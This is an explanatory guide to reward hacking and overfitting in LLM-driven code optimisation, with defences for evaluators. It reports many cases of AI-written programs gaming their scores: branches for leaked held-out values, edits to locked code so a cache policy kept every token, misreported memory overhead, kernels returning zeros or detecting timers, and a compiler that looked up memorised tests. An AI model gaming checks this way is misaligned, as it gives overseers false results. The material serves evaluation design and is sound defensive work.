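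Some programs contained errors in code that never ran during the search. The lookup-argument task has to support two number systems, but the measured configurations used only one. In its code for the other, Gemini wrote a constant of more than eight billion that was off by 5, and no test in the search ran that line. GPT-5.5 got the constant right on the same task, and its program was still 27.2× as fast on the held-out case. In a sampling task, Opus compiled versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and used the 32-dimension version for every other size, which failed on the held-out case with 24 dimensions.

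An optimisation strategy can be fitted to the data it was measured on. The bucket task adds points into numbered buckets. In the measured data the points were spread evenly, while in the held-out data one bucket received about 38% of them. Gemini had assigned each bucket to a single thread lane, which works well when the points are spread evenly but poorly when one lane has to do over a third of the work. Opus used a different data structure that also assumed an even spread, and its gain fell from 8.36× to 1.18×, which still counts as a success.

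The scoring formula contributed to another of these failures. Opus's program for the Ising model, a simulation of magnetism, ran at 0.96× the original's speed on both of the larger measured grids. It won because the geometric mean gave full credit for a gain on the smallest grid. On the held-out grid it ran at 0.94×.

Some failures on held-out checks are benign. In the wave-equation task, the original program already reached 97% of the hardware's limit on the held-out size, so no program could have been much faster there. The improvement at smaller sizes was real.

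**Disclosed cases.** Three of the twelve cryptography task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration. One included the name of the hash function used in the held-out test, SHAKE128, and Gemini's winning program contained a branch labelled "SHAKE128 Fast Path". Four winners did something similar, and the headline figure counts all four as successes. Counting them as failures and leaving out the two benign cases gives 18 of 53, or 34%.

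### Taking the hint away

Gallego then reran the three disclosed tasks with all three models, once with the disclosure and once without it. With the disclosure, four of the nine winning programs contained a branch for the held-out case. Without it, the same four model-task pairs produced no such branch. GPT-5.5 wrote one new branch of this kind without the disclosure, for a standard hash width it could have known from public documents, but it tuned every width equally, and the gain transferred.

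The number of programs that passed the held-out check barely changed, from seven of nine with the disclosure to eight without it. In the hash tasks, the general code turned out to be fast on the held-out case anyway. The third task, a transform used in lattice cryptography, depends on a number called the modulus, and the held-out modulus requires different arithmetic:

| Model | Held-out speed, modulus disclosed | Held-out speed, modulus removed |
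|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31× | 0.68× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | wrong output | 2.29× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54× | 2.17× |

Gallego interprets the first row as evidence that a leak had hidden a real failure. This is plausible because GPT-5.5's disclosed version had a separate routine for the held-out modulus. But each cell comes from a single search, and the other two models' speeds changed by at least as much in the opposite direction. The disappearance of the four branches is better evidence than any of these speeds.

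The main study also ran only one search per task and model. It used a single chip, an M1 Pro, and covered only GPU programs. In a small replication with Opus, one successful program transferred again, and another search found no gain the second time. The third search, on sumcheck, produced almost the same held-out slowdown (0.890× against 0.894×) through a different shortcut. Searches may therefore be consistently pushed towards some exploit, although which one they find seems to depend on luck.

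An LLM assigned the failure types and the author reviewed them. A second LLM, working blind, agreed on the failure type for 15 of 21 programs and on whether the failure was benign for 18 of 21. Several failures are small, with held-out speeds between 0.92× and 0.97×.

### What three configurations can prove

Gallego's paper also gives a limit on how far a measured score can exceed the true one:

r = B√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

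With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's true average score is more than r below its measured average. Here β is the accepted risk that this limit fails, B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores on one configuration, k is the total number of bits of feedback the search receives, and N is the number of configurations. The configurations have to be independent random draws from the conditions that matter.

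The proof uses the same counting of histories as before. For a program chosen before the draw, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that its measured average is too high by more than r at no more than

e^(−2Nr²/B²)

With k bits of feedback, the search can produce at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ different programs, including the starting one. Setting

2ᵏ⁺¹ × e^(−2Nr²/B²) = β

and solving for r gives the formula.

Take a search with ten rounds, one bit of feedback per round, three configurations and a 5% risk. Then k = 10, N = 3 and β = 0.05, so

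r = B√((11 × 0.693 + 3.00) / 6) = 1.33B

The score can't vary by more than B, so a margin of 1.33B doesn't constrain it. To bring r down to 0.1B, the search would need about 530 configurations. Gallego's loop actually returned three speeds per round as 64-bit numbers, or 1,920 bits over ten rounds. With that many bits, r is 14.9B, and reducing it to 0.1B would take about 67,000 configurations.

If a fresh set is used only once, on a single frozen program, the margin r needs only the ln(1/β) term. About 150 configurations then give an r of 0.1B. With one configuration, as in Gallego's held-out check, r is still 1.22B. Such a check can expose a bad program, as Gallego's did 14 times, but passing it gives no statistical guarantee.

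This is a worst-case limit, and real searches may do much better. It can't be tightened by much in general, because Gallego also describes a search that comes close to it. In that search, there are twelve kinds of configuration, arranged in six pairs, and a program can run faster on one kind in a pair by running slower on the other. One comparison per pair shows which kind is more common in the test set, and the final program favours that kind in each pair. Its true average doesn't change, but in a simulation with 48 configurations, six comparisons raised the measured score by 14 points out of 100.

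That attack requires the program to recognise the configuration it is running on. If the held-out value comes from a short public list, such as the standard moduli in cryptography, a program can include a branch for each. If it comes from 100,000 equally likely sizes, a program with a hundred branches will almost certainly miss it. Gallego proves that for a program which treats at most L named values differently, the average inflation is at most

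2σL√(μ/N)

where σ is the largest change in score it can make on one configuration and μ is the probability of the likeliest value. With 128 branches, 2,048 configurations and 100,000 possible sizes, this is 0.018σ. In a simulation with values that the program could list, the inflation was about 0.14σ.

The proof doesn't cover conditions on a range, such as "if the size is above 1,000", or strategies like those in the bucket task. Finding these requires running the program on different data.

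### Larger programs and longer searches

In SpecBench, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, the 90th-percentile gap between visible and held-out results grows by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a program's lines of code. Program size explains only part of the variation (R² = 0.21), and some small tasks also have wide gaps.

The "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs came from one of these runs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search discarded it in favour of the lookup program, which had the higher visible score.

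Adding tests to the visible suite helped in some cases. When Zhao and colleagues included tests that combine features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. They suggest that more tests help a capable agent that lacked feedback, but not one that finds the work too hard.

Human supervision doesn't remove the gap either. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote another C compiler under continuous human supervision, using a standard suite of more than 900 C programs as its target. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The standard suite contains only valid programs, so nothing in development had tested whether the compiler rejected invalid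 ones.

An earlier study by the same team is closer to code optimisation. Three models worked for 100 steps on each task, scored on a public measure while a private one stayed hidden:

| Benchmark | Public measure | Private measure | Public gain without private gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, 43 GPU tasks | Speed of the kernel alone | Training speed of whole models | 73.8% |
| ALE-Bench, 10 algorithm tasks | Score on a few test cases | Score on the full set | 46.8% |

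On KernelBench, the share of tasks that improved on the public test exceeded the share that improved on the private test by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and 57.8 at step 100. Longer searches mostly added improvements that didn't appear on the private test.

Zhao and colleagues call all of these cases reward hacking, but that label is too strong for KernelBench. Any private result at or below 1.0× counts as hacking there, yet a kernel may take up so little of a model's training time that timing noise hides a real speedup. ALE-Bench compares the same kind of score on more cases, so its 46.8% is a cleaner measure of overfitting. Zhao and colleagues also asked the model to review its own history for exploits whenever the public score improved. This lowered the reported reward-hacking rate from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

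### When the validation set is small

Many teams use a second set of tests, called a validation set, to choose among candidates. If the set is small, picking the candidate with the best score mostly selects for luck, just as picking the fastest of many noisy timings does.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found this in searches for agent designs, which are programs that organise several LLM calls to answer a question. Because a single evaluation can cost $1–10, such searches typically score each design on about 100 questions, including repeats. The researchers scored their designs on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and then tested them on the 2025 problems.

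Every automated search produced a design whose accuracy fell by more than 10% from validation to test. The 2025 problems may be harder, but the accuracy of a hand-written design fell by only about 5%. That design, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, beat all the evolved designs on the test.

Re-running the evolved designs ten times on the 2024 problems separated the effect of luck from that of the change of year. Their accuracy was lower than the search had reported on the same problems, so part of the original score was noise. More repetition reduces this noise, but getting the standard deviation down to 0.5% would take over 60 runs of each question, more than 20 times the usual compute.

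An evaluation cascade was cheaper and led to a design that generalised better, though that design did only about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. Gideoni and colleagues recommend reporting final results on the equivalent of at least 300 questions.

### A procedure for a long search

1. **Make three separate pools.** The search pool supplies the scores that the loop uses. The validation pool answers occasional questions about promising candidates. The final pool is for one program, once. The shop should split its queries by week or by customer, because a random split puts near-copies of the same query in all three pools. The agent must not be able to read the last two. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, point out that several optimisation systems let their agents read the evaluator's source, so that a search can fit the fixed test cases.

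2. **Set a budget of questions.** The validation pool should answer only "better by the required margin" or "not better". For a score between 0 and 1, a margin of error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound above gives these sizes:

| Questions | Random cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 530 |
| 50 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 3,650 |
| 100, stopping at the third "better" | 750 |

A speedup has no upper limit, so the team has to cap it or score something bounded, such as the share of queries that run at least 5% faster. Held-out checks from parallel searches count toward the same budget, as does each time an engineer looks at a validation result and changes the prompt.

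3. **Draw fresh cases.** The shop can fill its final pool with queries recorded after the search has ended. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) did this with its final data, which it assembled only once the agent had finished. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) tested its search method on ten programming contests that took place after the model's published knowledge cutoff. When the validation budget runs out, the team can move those cases into the search pool and draw new ones. Searching for new bad workloads, as AICHILLES does, also supplies fresh cases, though not a random sample of real use.

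4. **Choose held-out values that nobody can guess.** A random size such as 1,371 is better than 1,024. In Gallego's study, the grids of 192 and 1,536 caught programs with special code for powers of two. The team should also vary the distribution of the data and the surrounding program, and check the prompt and task description for anything that gives the held-out values away. Forbidding special cases in the prompt is no substitute. The sumcheck instructions banned building settings into the code as constants, so the program read d from its input, as required, and then branched on it.

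5. **Measure held-out speed as well as correctness.** The frozen winner has to give correct results on the final pool and beat the baseline there by a margin that matters to the owner. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) likewise advises reporting a private score beside the public one for contest problems. The ratio of the two gains is worth recording too. A program that is 8× as fast in the search and 1.2× on the final pool may be worth using, but the team should expect 1.2×.

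6. **Reject a program that fails, and find out why.** *SoL-Pi* (2026), which searches for ways to make agents use fewer tokens, rejects any candidate that fails its final check and does no further optimisation in response. A team that does want to repair the fault and search again needs a new final pool. A text search for branches on particular values is a cheap way to find the cause, although it would have missed the multiplication routine that fell to 0.34×. Gallego recommends publishing the reason for each failure along with the failure rate, because the rate alone mixes exploits with programs that had no room to improve.

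## Protecting the evaluator from the code it scores

Held-out test cases catch a program that works only on the inputs it was tuned for. They don't help when the evaluator has a flaw, because a program that exploits the flaw to score well without doing the work can usually do so on any input. The evaluator therefore has to treat every candidate as untrusted code that may break or change anything it can reach.

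### Checking that the output obeys the task

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a key-value cache. For long prompts this cache can take up as much memory as the model itself, so an eviction policy decides which tokens to discard. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for better policies, scoring each one by how well the model could still answer questions about the text.

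In one set of four runs, two winning policies scored 95.6 on the full benchmark while supposedly discarding 88% of the tokens. The same model scored 95.7 with nothing discarded. The researchers inspected the tokens and found that both policies kept all of them. The original code sorted the tokens by importance and returned the top k, but an edit had removed the step that cut the list to k. The surrounding code didn't check that the policy stayed within its budget, and the evaluator checked only the model's answers. The search had used a small part of the benchmark, but running the full benchmark couldn't expose the fault because it didn't check the number of tokens kept either.

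With the missing step restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best existing policy in the comparison scored 70.6, so neither winner improved on it.

The missing safeguard was an output invariant, a condition that every valid output must satisfy whatever its quality. For a text of L tokens and a budget of k, the policy must return exactly k different positions, all between 0 and L − 1. The repaired evaluator treats any violation as invalid output instead of giving it a low score. Poudel and colleagues don't require an exact count from policies that keep whole blocks of 20 tokens. A limit of one block above the budget would let these policies round up to a whole block and still catch a policy that keeps everything.

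Asking what a program could leave out helps to find the invariants for a task. In a search for ways to spread a model's experts across processors, one candidate balanced the load by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Cheng and colleagues, who ran the search, now require at least one copy of each expert.

A score close to a known limit is also a reason to look at the code, as it was when the score was 95.6 and the limit was 95.7. Google Cloud advises checking the evaluation time, since a program that finishes in microseconds is probably returning stored answers.

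### Measuring from outside the candidate

An evaluator should never rely on a number that a candidate reports about itself. In *VULCAN* (2027, first released in December 2025), Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write caching heuristics, which are rules for choosing what to remove from a full cache. They tested the heuristics in the simulator libCacheSim. Each heuristic reports how many bytes of bookkeeping it keeps per object, and the simulator uses that figure to decide whether a new object fits.

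Over fifty rounds of a simple evolutionary loop, several caching heuristics, including the best one, reported 16 bytes of overhead per object while using up to 40. If each object were 100 bytes, the simulator could count 116 bytes for an object that takes 140, and would then admit about 21% more objects than the cache can hold. More objects in the cache mean more hits, so the mistake raised the score. After the researchers corrected the figures by hand, the best heuristic still beat a first-in, first-out rule by 1.2–13.7%, about as much as several human designs did.

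A later, more capable set-up let the agent Claude Code explore the simulator's code and run tests. Of the ten heuristics it produced, four overwrote internal values that heuristics are supposed only to read. One contained a double-free bug, which releases the same piece of memory twice and can crash a program or corrupt its data. The evaluator missed this bug because the simulator has two ways to remove an object, and the evaluator used only the one that didn't trigger it. Heuristics from the simpler loop also passed with memory-safety bugs for the same reason.

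If the evaluator measures memory through the operating system or its own allocator, a wrong report from the code can't affect the score. The memory bugs require either memory-error detectors and wider tests, or a language that doesn't allow them.

### Vulcan's narrower interface

Dwivedula and colleagues first tried a very tight restriction, in which an existing rule picked eight objects and the model's code only chose which of them to remove. This eliminated the safety bugs but also nearly all the gains. The best heuristic built on the standard "least recently used" rule improved on first-in, first-out by 0.05–7.76%, compared with 0.04–7.53% for the unmodified rule.

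The Vulcan system gives the model more information but no more control. The model writes one of two kinds of function, neither of which keeps data between calls. A RANK function gives each object a score, and trusted code sorts the objects and removes the lowest. A VALUE function returns a single number, such as how many servers to run. For statistics such as moving averages and percentiles, the model attaches "listeners", which are components that people have written and reviewed once.

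The model writes its function in Anvil, a small language without pointers, arrays, recursion or unbounded loops. Any valid Anvil program therefore finishes, leaks no memory and never accesses memory it shouldn't, provided the trusted code it calls is safe too. Anvil compiles to C in under a second and adds no delay when the program runs.

The restriction didn't hurt the search. On the spot-instance problem, Vulcan and an unrestricted search each ran for 100 rounds of OpenEvolve, and Vulcan's scheduler saved 1.7 times as much relative to a simple baseline. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest that the smaller search space helped because the model used its attempts on the decision itself. The full system also saved about 2.6 times as much as a version without the listeners.

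That scheduler only has to choose among three actions, which suits a narrow interface. A task that needs a new data structure would probably lose more under one. Anvil also doesn't guarantee anything about the score. Some listeners use more memory as the number of objects grows, and the evaluator still has to count that memory.

### Fixing the conditions of the test at run time

A candidate can also change the conditions under which the evaluator tests it. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) faced this risk in a contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy as fast as possible. The AI system could rewrite any part of the training program, including the part that measured accuracy.

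The environment lets a candidate program choose its own settings, then overrides the ones that matter. When the program starts, the environment substitutes its own training data, validation data, text length and loss function, which is the formula that measures the model's errors. It also prevents the program from changing the masks that hide the text the model has to predict.

Replacing the loss function rules out legitimate improvements to how the program computes it. Jin and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that a future version could check whether a new loss function is equivalent to the old one. Their search still cut training time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds.

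The same approach works for the online shop. The evaluator should pass in the number of products, the thread count, the time limit and the random seed when it launches each candidate. If the candidate reads these settings from a configuration file it can edit, they are part of the program under test.

### Separating the candidate from the scorer

A candidate that runs in the same process as the evaluator can reach the evaluator's clock, its stored answers and its comparison code. GenProg deleted the answer files using only ordinary file access.

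A safer arrangement uses two processes. The parent process keeps the expected answers and runs the clock. It starts the candidate under a separate user account with no network access, sends it one input, and stops the clock only when the complete output has arrived. It then checks a copy of the output. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU code, runs each submission in its own process, computes the reference answers elsewhere, and checks that the run has not changed the timing functions.

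Such checks need tests of their own. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined 716 results for AI-written GPU kernels and found no timing violations. But its timing checks had caught only two of three planted violations, missing the one that did its work where the timer didn't measure it. The 716 results could therefore still include violations of that kind.

Google Cloud recommends putting the scoring code in a separate file that the LLM can't see. A candidate program could still open that file when it runs, unless permissions prevent it. Google Cloud also suggests running each candidate twice on the same input and comparing the outputs. This catches candidates that rely on luck, but a program that stored its first answer would pass.

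Giving each agent a separate folder doesn't protect the evaluator either. In Vesper, the system behind the circle-packing runs of Ishibashi and colleagues, every agent works in its own Git worktree, a linked copy of the project. This lets four agents work at once without overwriting each other's files, which made the runs 3.2 to 3.9 times as fast. However, each copy includes the evaluation code next to the algorithm. A team with this set-up should compute the official score with a clean copy that the agents can't edit.

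### Limiting edits and checking the rest

In a later, longer run, Poudel and colleagues relied on the comment markers that show which code the model may change. They put only the formula for scoring tokens inside the markers and kept the function that selects the top k outside them.

At iteration 1,073, the best program was a legitimate one that scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 of the team's best policy. At iteration 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 replaced it. The new program had rewritten the locked function and removed the same step as before, so it again kept every token. The search didn't retain the legitimate program.

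OpenEvolve's default prompt didn't mention the markers, and the code that applied the model's edits accepted changes anywhere in the file. Earlier in the run, another edit outside the markers had cut a data structure from 22 fields to 5. Poudel and colleagues recommend naming the editable region in the prompt and rejecting any edit outside it.

Google Cloud advises confirming that the code outside the markers is unchanged, by comparing either the text or its parsed structure. A simpler method is to paste only the marked block from each candidate into a clean copy of the program. Neither method stops the block from altering other code once it is running, so the evaluator still needs to run in a separate process.

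**Scoped edits and full rewrites.** Cheng and colleagues found that reward hacking was more frequent and harder to spot when the model could rewrite whole files than when it was limited to scoped edits, which change selected passages. They give examples but no rates. In a task about placing language models on GPUs, a full rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit. The program then caught the error and carried on without a limit. In a task about copying data between clouds, the model was supposed to improve only the function that finds routes. A full rewrite left out some of the data and cut the cost by 90%.

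Cheng and colleagues argue that restricting edits to a marked block would have protected the memory limit, because the limit can sit outside that block. This works only if the software enforces the markers, and Poudel and colleagues saw locked code change in OpenEvolve, the same system Cheng and colleagues were using.

Scoped edits make the search somewhat less varied, since a new design may need a different structure. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with scoped edits and switching to full rewrites when the search needs bigger changes, after removing any code the model doesn't need to change.

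How a restriction affects scores depends on what the editable block contains. In five of Poudel and colleagues' early runs, each 500 iterations long, the documentation listed 17 measurements that a policy could use, but the starting code used only five. No program used the three measurements that the team's best policy relies on, and the best legitimate score was about 73. After they narrowed the block to the scoring formula and made the better measurements required inputs, a single run of the same length reached 90.1.

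### Static checks, model reviewers and prompts

Some violations show up only in the code. A static check searches the code for forbidden constructs without running it. Google Cloud suggests rejecting Python programs that use system modules, run text as code or look up attributes by name. Many legitimate programs also do these things, so a broad list of forbidden constructs wrongly rejects some of them.

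A narrow rule causes fewer false positives. While building SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues saw patches that ran faster only when they detected that they were being timed. Their check examines only the lines a patch adds and looks for code that identifies its caller, which a real speedup never needs.

Li and colleagues measured how well six GPU kernel validators detect rule violations, such as calling a library routine when the task asks for new code. One of the six uses a static scan. The researchers also tested a run-time screen, which flags a program if its own code accounts for half or less of the running time.

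A second model can review each candidate instead. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested this in *EvilGenie* on 154 hard programming problems, with tests that the coding agents could read and change. They also tried detecting changes to the test files. A person checked every solution that any method flagged.

| Method | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Static scan, planted violations of the expected kind (Li and colleagues) | 1 of 56 | – |
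| Static scan, other programs (Li and colleagues) | 166 of 338 | – |
| Run-time screen (Li and colleagues) | 0 of 33 | 48 of 75 |
| GPT-5 as reviewer (Gabor and colleagues) | 2 of 12 | 3 in 308 solutions |

The static scan caught almost all the violations it was designed to detect and about half of the others. The four validators that never checked how a program computed its result did worse, missing 62–80% of the same 338 programs. Some of these violations are disputed, though. In a blind review, Li and colleagues' audit passed only an estimated 63% of the programs that human reviewers considered clean, partly because the reviewers allowed more use of libraries.

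GPT-5's two misses and two of its false alarms came from nine problems with faulty tests, such as tests that accept only one of several valid answers. On the other 145 problems, it missed no exploit that any method had flagged. But with so few exploits in the sample, the real miss rate could be much higher. Even a reviewer that caught 12 out of 12 could have a true miss rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence. The figures also exclude any exploit that no method flagged.

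Detecting changes to the test files was misleading. Gemini deleted or modified a test file in seven runs, but its solution was correct every time. Agents that memorised the answers only needed to read the files, so this method couldn't catch them.

In Vesper, a cheaper model reviews each candidate after scoring, and flagged programs can't become parents. For the same number of tokens, the stronger model's runs produced about a quarter fewer candidates with the reviewer than without it. Nobody checked the flags by hand, so the shares that Ishibashi and colleagues report are flag rates, from which we can infer little about how accurate the flags were.

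In a long search, even a reviewer that rarely misses an exploit is likely to let one through. In one of Vesper's settings, the reviewer flagged an average of 92 candidates per run. If a reviewer had an independent 5% chance of missing each exploit, the chance that at least one of 92 would get through would be 99%.

Reviewers are still useful as a later layer. For *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), two models reviewed 453 kernels that had already passed hidden tests and beaten a properly configured baseline, and the audit confirmed six more exploits. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a sensible order, in which a static check confirms that the program can reach the new code before a model looks for known kinds of exploit. The model also has a label for unknown kinds.

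Instructions are easy to add to the prompt. Google Cloud suggests stating that a solution which breaks a given constraint is invalid whatever its score. Such a statement can prevent misunderstandings, and Poudel and colleagues expect stronger reasoning models to respect unenforced rules more often. Neither source measures the effect, however, and the warnings that Zhou and colleagues put in their prompts were not enough, so the evaluator still has to enforce the rules.

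### How one exploit spreads, and how to clean up

In Vesper, most parents come from the top fifth of the programs on each island. Each island holds at most five programs, so the top fifth is a single program, and an exploit that ranks first immediately becomes the parent of most new candidates on its island. The islands form a ring, so the exploit can reach all five islands after the second round of copying between neighbours.

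Legitimate programs may be unable to regain the top place. A policy that really discards most of the tokens can't be expected to match one that keeps them all, so further searching would not have displaced the score of 95.6. Meanwhile, the system deletes lower-scoring programs, including legitimate ones, to make room.

Repairing the evaluator doesn't undo this, because the archive still contains scores from the old version. If the repaired evaluator scores only new candidates, the exploit keeps its score of 95.6, and the search continues to use it as a parent and as an example in prompts. A new policy that legitimately scored 85 would appear worse than the exploit.

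The team should therefore pause the search and rescore every stored program with the repaired evaluator. It doesn't need to delete every descendant of a program that used the exploit, since some may have dropped the exploit and kept a useful idea. It must also reset the record of the best score, along with any summaries or advice that the system wrote for later prompts based on the false result.

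If a program exploits the evaluator, the team can go back to the last top-scoring program that did not. Poudel and colleagues did this when they reported the program from iteration 1,073 as the result of their run. Going back is much easier if the system stores the evaluator's version with each score and saves every candidate outside the working population.

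## A worked example with GPU kernels

A GPU kernel performs one operation on a graphics processor, such as multiplying two matrices. Kernels are a popular target for AI-driven optimisation because AI companies spend heavily on running them, and because the PyTorch library provides correct outputs to check a new kernel against and a baseline speed to compare it with.

KernelBench, which a Stanford group released in 2025, has 250 such tasks: 100 single operations (level 1), 100 short chains of operations (level 2) and 50 whole networks (level 3). Its original evaluator ran the candidate and the PyTorch version on five random inputs of one fixed size and accepted the candidate if the outputs were close enough. The score was PyTorch's time divided by the candidate's.

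This evaluator had basic flaws. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update, *KernelBench v0.1*, describes kernels that did nothing. Their output occupied the same memory as PyTorch's correct answer, so the evaluator found the right numbers there. Other kernels ran on a queue that the timer didn't cover. Many tasks were small enough that starting the kernel took much of the measured time, so the lab enlarged them to last roughly 1 to 15 milliseconds.

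Some tasks were themselves faulty. *KernelBench-Verified* found three level 2 tasks whose correct output is always zero, including one that subtracts the mean of a single number from that number. GPT-5.5 returned zeros and scored between 34× and 235×. No correctness check can reject those zeros, because they are the right answer, so *KernelBench-Verified* removed the tasks.

### Varying the input values

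ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. KernelBench tests it on numbers between 0 and 1, where there is nothing to replace. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checks whether the input measures 4,096 × 393,216, the size given in the task, and if so returns it unchanged. This scored 374×. The kernel computes a real ReLU at any other size, so testing more sizes would not have exposed the shortcut.

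*KernelBench-Verified* therefore keeps the input size but changes the values, testing each kernel on the original input and on copies multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negated copy exposes the ReLU shortcut and caught most of the failures. The scaled copies catch numerical mistakes. For example, one kernel computed a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which loses accuracy when the two are nearly equal. It passed on the original input but was off by up to 0.24 on the tripled one.

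### Why a tensor of zeros passes

KernelBench accepts an output x in place of the reference y if every element satisfies

|x − y| ≤ a + r|y|

For 16-bit numbers, a and r are both 0.01. Another task, softmax, turns each row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 numbers, so the average share is about 0.0000025. A kernel that returns all zeros therefore has an average error of about 0.0000025, which is about 4,000 times smaller than the 0.01 that the check allows.

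*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports two incorrect softmax kernels that got through this gap. One wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283× speedup. The researchers investigated it only because memory speed makes such a speedup impossible. The other scored a believable 1.741× and was their best result for two days. It had applied softmax separately to each 1,024-number piece of a row, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1.

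Their remedy is to measure the error relative to the size of the answer:

‖x − y‖ / ‖y‖ < 0.02

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. For a tensor of zeros the ratio is exactly 1, or 50 times the limit. For the kernel that worked in pieces it is roughly 383. The researchers also check that softmax rows add up to 1, an output invariant that catches both kernels. Of the 60 level 1 tasks they examined, zeros passed on four with the 16-bit tolerance and on two with the stricter 32-bit one.

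Tightening the tolerance can raise the average speedup without making any kernel faster, because the average includes only kernels judged correct. When *KernelBench-Verified* cut its tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 for the same set of kernels, the share of level 1 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, and the model's average speedup rose from 0.90× to 1.25×. The stricter tolerance mostly rejected kernels that add up long lists of numbers, where rounding errors build up, and these tended to be slow.

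### Varying the shapes and using a 64-bit reference

Kernels work through data in blocks, and a row that doesn't fill its last block needs padding. For softmax the padding has to be −∞, because e^−∞ = 0 adds nothing to the total. Suppose a kernel pads with 0 instead, and e⁰ = 1. On the row (1, 2, 3), padded to four numbers, the total should be

e¹ + e² + e³ = 30.2

but comes out as 31.2, so the shares add up to 0.97. A row of 256 numbers fills its blocks exactly and gives the right answer.

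In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted this mistake and eight others in kernels to test a stronger evaluator. The evaluator draws new sizes for each test, including awkward ones such as 3 and 1,025, and compares the output with a reference computed in 64-bit arithmetic. It rejected all nine faulty kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones. The softmax kernel failed six of ten tests at awkward sizes and none of ten at regular sizes.

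Sarkar also reports that all nine pass an ordinary fixed-size check. That is believable for the padding mistake but odd for some of the others. For example, one kernel doubles every output because it leaves a factor of ½ out of the GELU function, and KernelBench's tolerance should catch that on inputs of ordinary size. Because the mistakes were planted, the study can't measure how often LLMs make them.

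A larger test used mutation testing. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, put 7,384 detectable faults into correct kernels for 188 KernelBench tasks. The original check missed 16.9% of them:

| Type of fault | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Plus becomes minus | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Rows and columns swapped | 14.4% |
| Boundary | Leftover items dropped | 22.9% |
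| Synchronisation | A thread doesn't wait for the others | 27.8% |
| Precision | Running total kept in 16 bits | 78.6% |

The changes in KernelBench-Verified raise the share of faults caught by another 8.5 percentage points, 4.0 from its four sets of input values and 4.5 from its tighter tolerance. It still misses most boundary faults because its input sizes never change. Du and colleagues found that two well-chosen inputs per task catch 98.0% of the faults, and 94.8% of faults that weren't used to choose the inputs.

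Du and colleagues also found that a harsh test can reject correct kernels. Two correct kernels may add 4,096 numbers in different orders and round differently. If the numbers have mixed signs and are 300 times their usual size, the rounding difference alone exceeds KernelBench's tolerance. When Du and colleagues rebuilt Sarkar's evaluator from its description, with values spanning six orders of magnitude, it rejected correct kernels 107 times. Their version may differ from the original, which had no false rejections on its 15 controls. Any team that adds extreme inputs should first run a few kernels it knows to be correct. It should also check the 64-bit reference, because on two KernelBench tasks PyTorch's own output was too far from the 64-bit result to pass.

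Researchers disagree about whether to vary the shapes at all. *KernelBench-Verified* fixes them on purpose, because writing a kernel for one known size is a normal way to make it fast. One GPT-5.5 kernel reached a 2.2× speedup with a loop of exactly 64 steps. But *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) found that some evolved kernels lost speed at sizes the search had not used, much as Gallego's did on held-out configurations, while a kernel for a larger network block kept its gain. The right choice depends on the owner's needs. If production uses a single size, a kernel that is fast only at that size is acceptable, provided it is still correct at other sizes or refuses to run on them.

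### A realistic baseline

NVIDIA's processors have special units for matrix multiplication called Tensor Cores. To use them on 32-bit numbers, a program must switch on TF32, a mode that keeps 19 of the 32 bits and can multiply matrices up to eight times as fast. PyTorch leaves TF32 off unless the user adds one line of code. A kernel that merely calls NVIDIA's matrix library with TF32 switched on therefore looks like a major advance over PyTorch's default.

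*KernelBench-Verified*, published in July 2026, switched TF32 on for the baseline as well and added the hidden input values. The average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models tested, fell from 1.43× to 0.88×. On level 1, the hidden inputs lowered its average from 1.37× to 1.17×, and TF32 lowered it further to 0.90×. On level 2, where matrix multiplication dominates, TF32 alone lowered it from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden inputs then lowered it only slightly, to 0.85×.

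The TF32 correction alone made a clear difference to at least one model on 53 of the 250 tasks, the hidden inputs alone did on 29, and both did on six.

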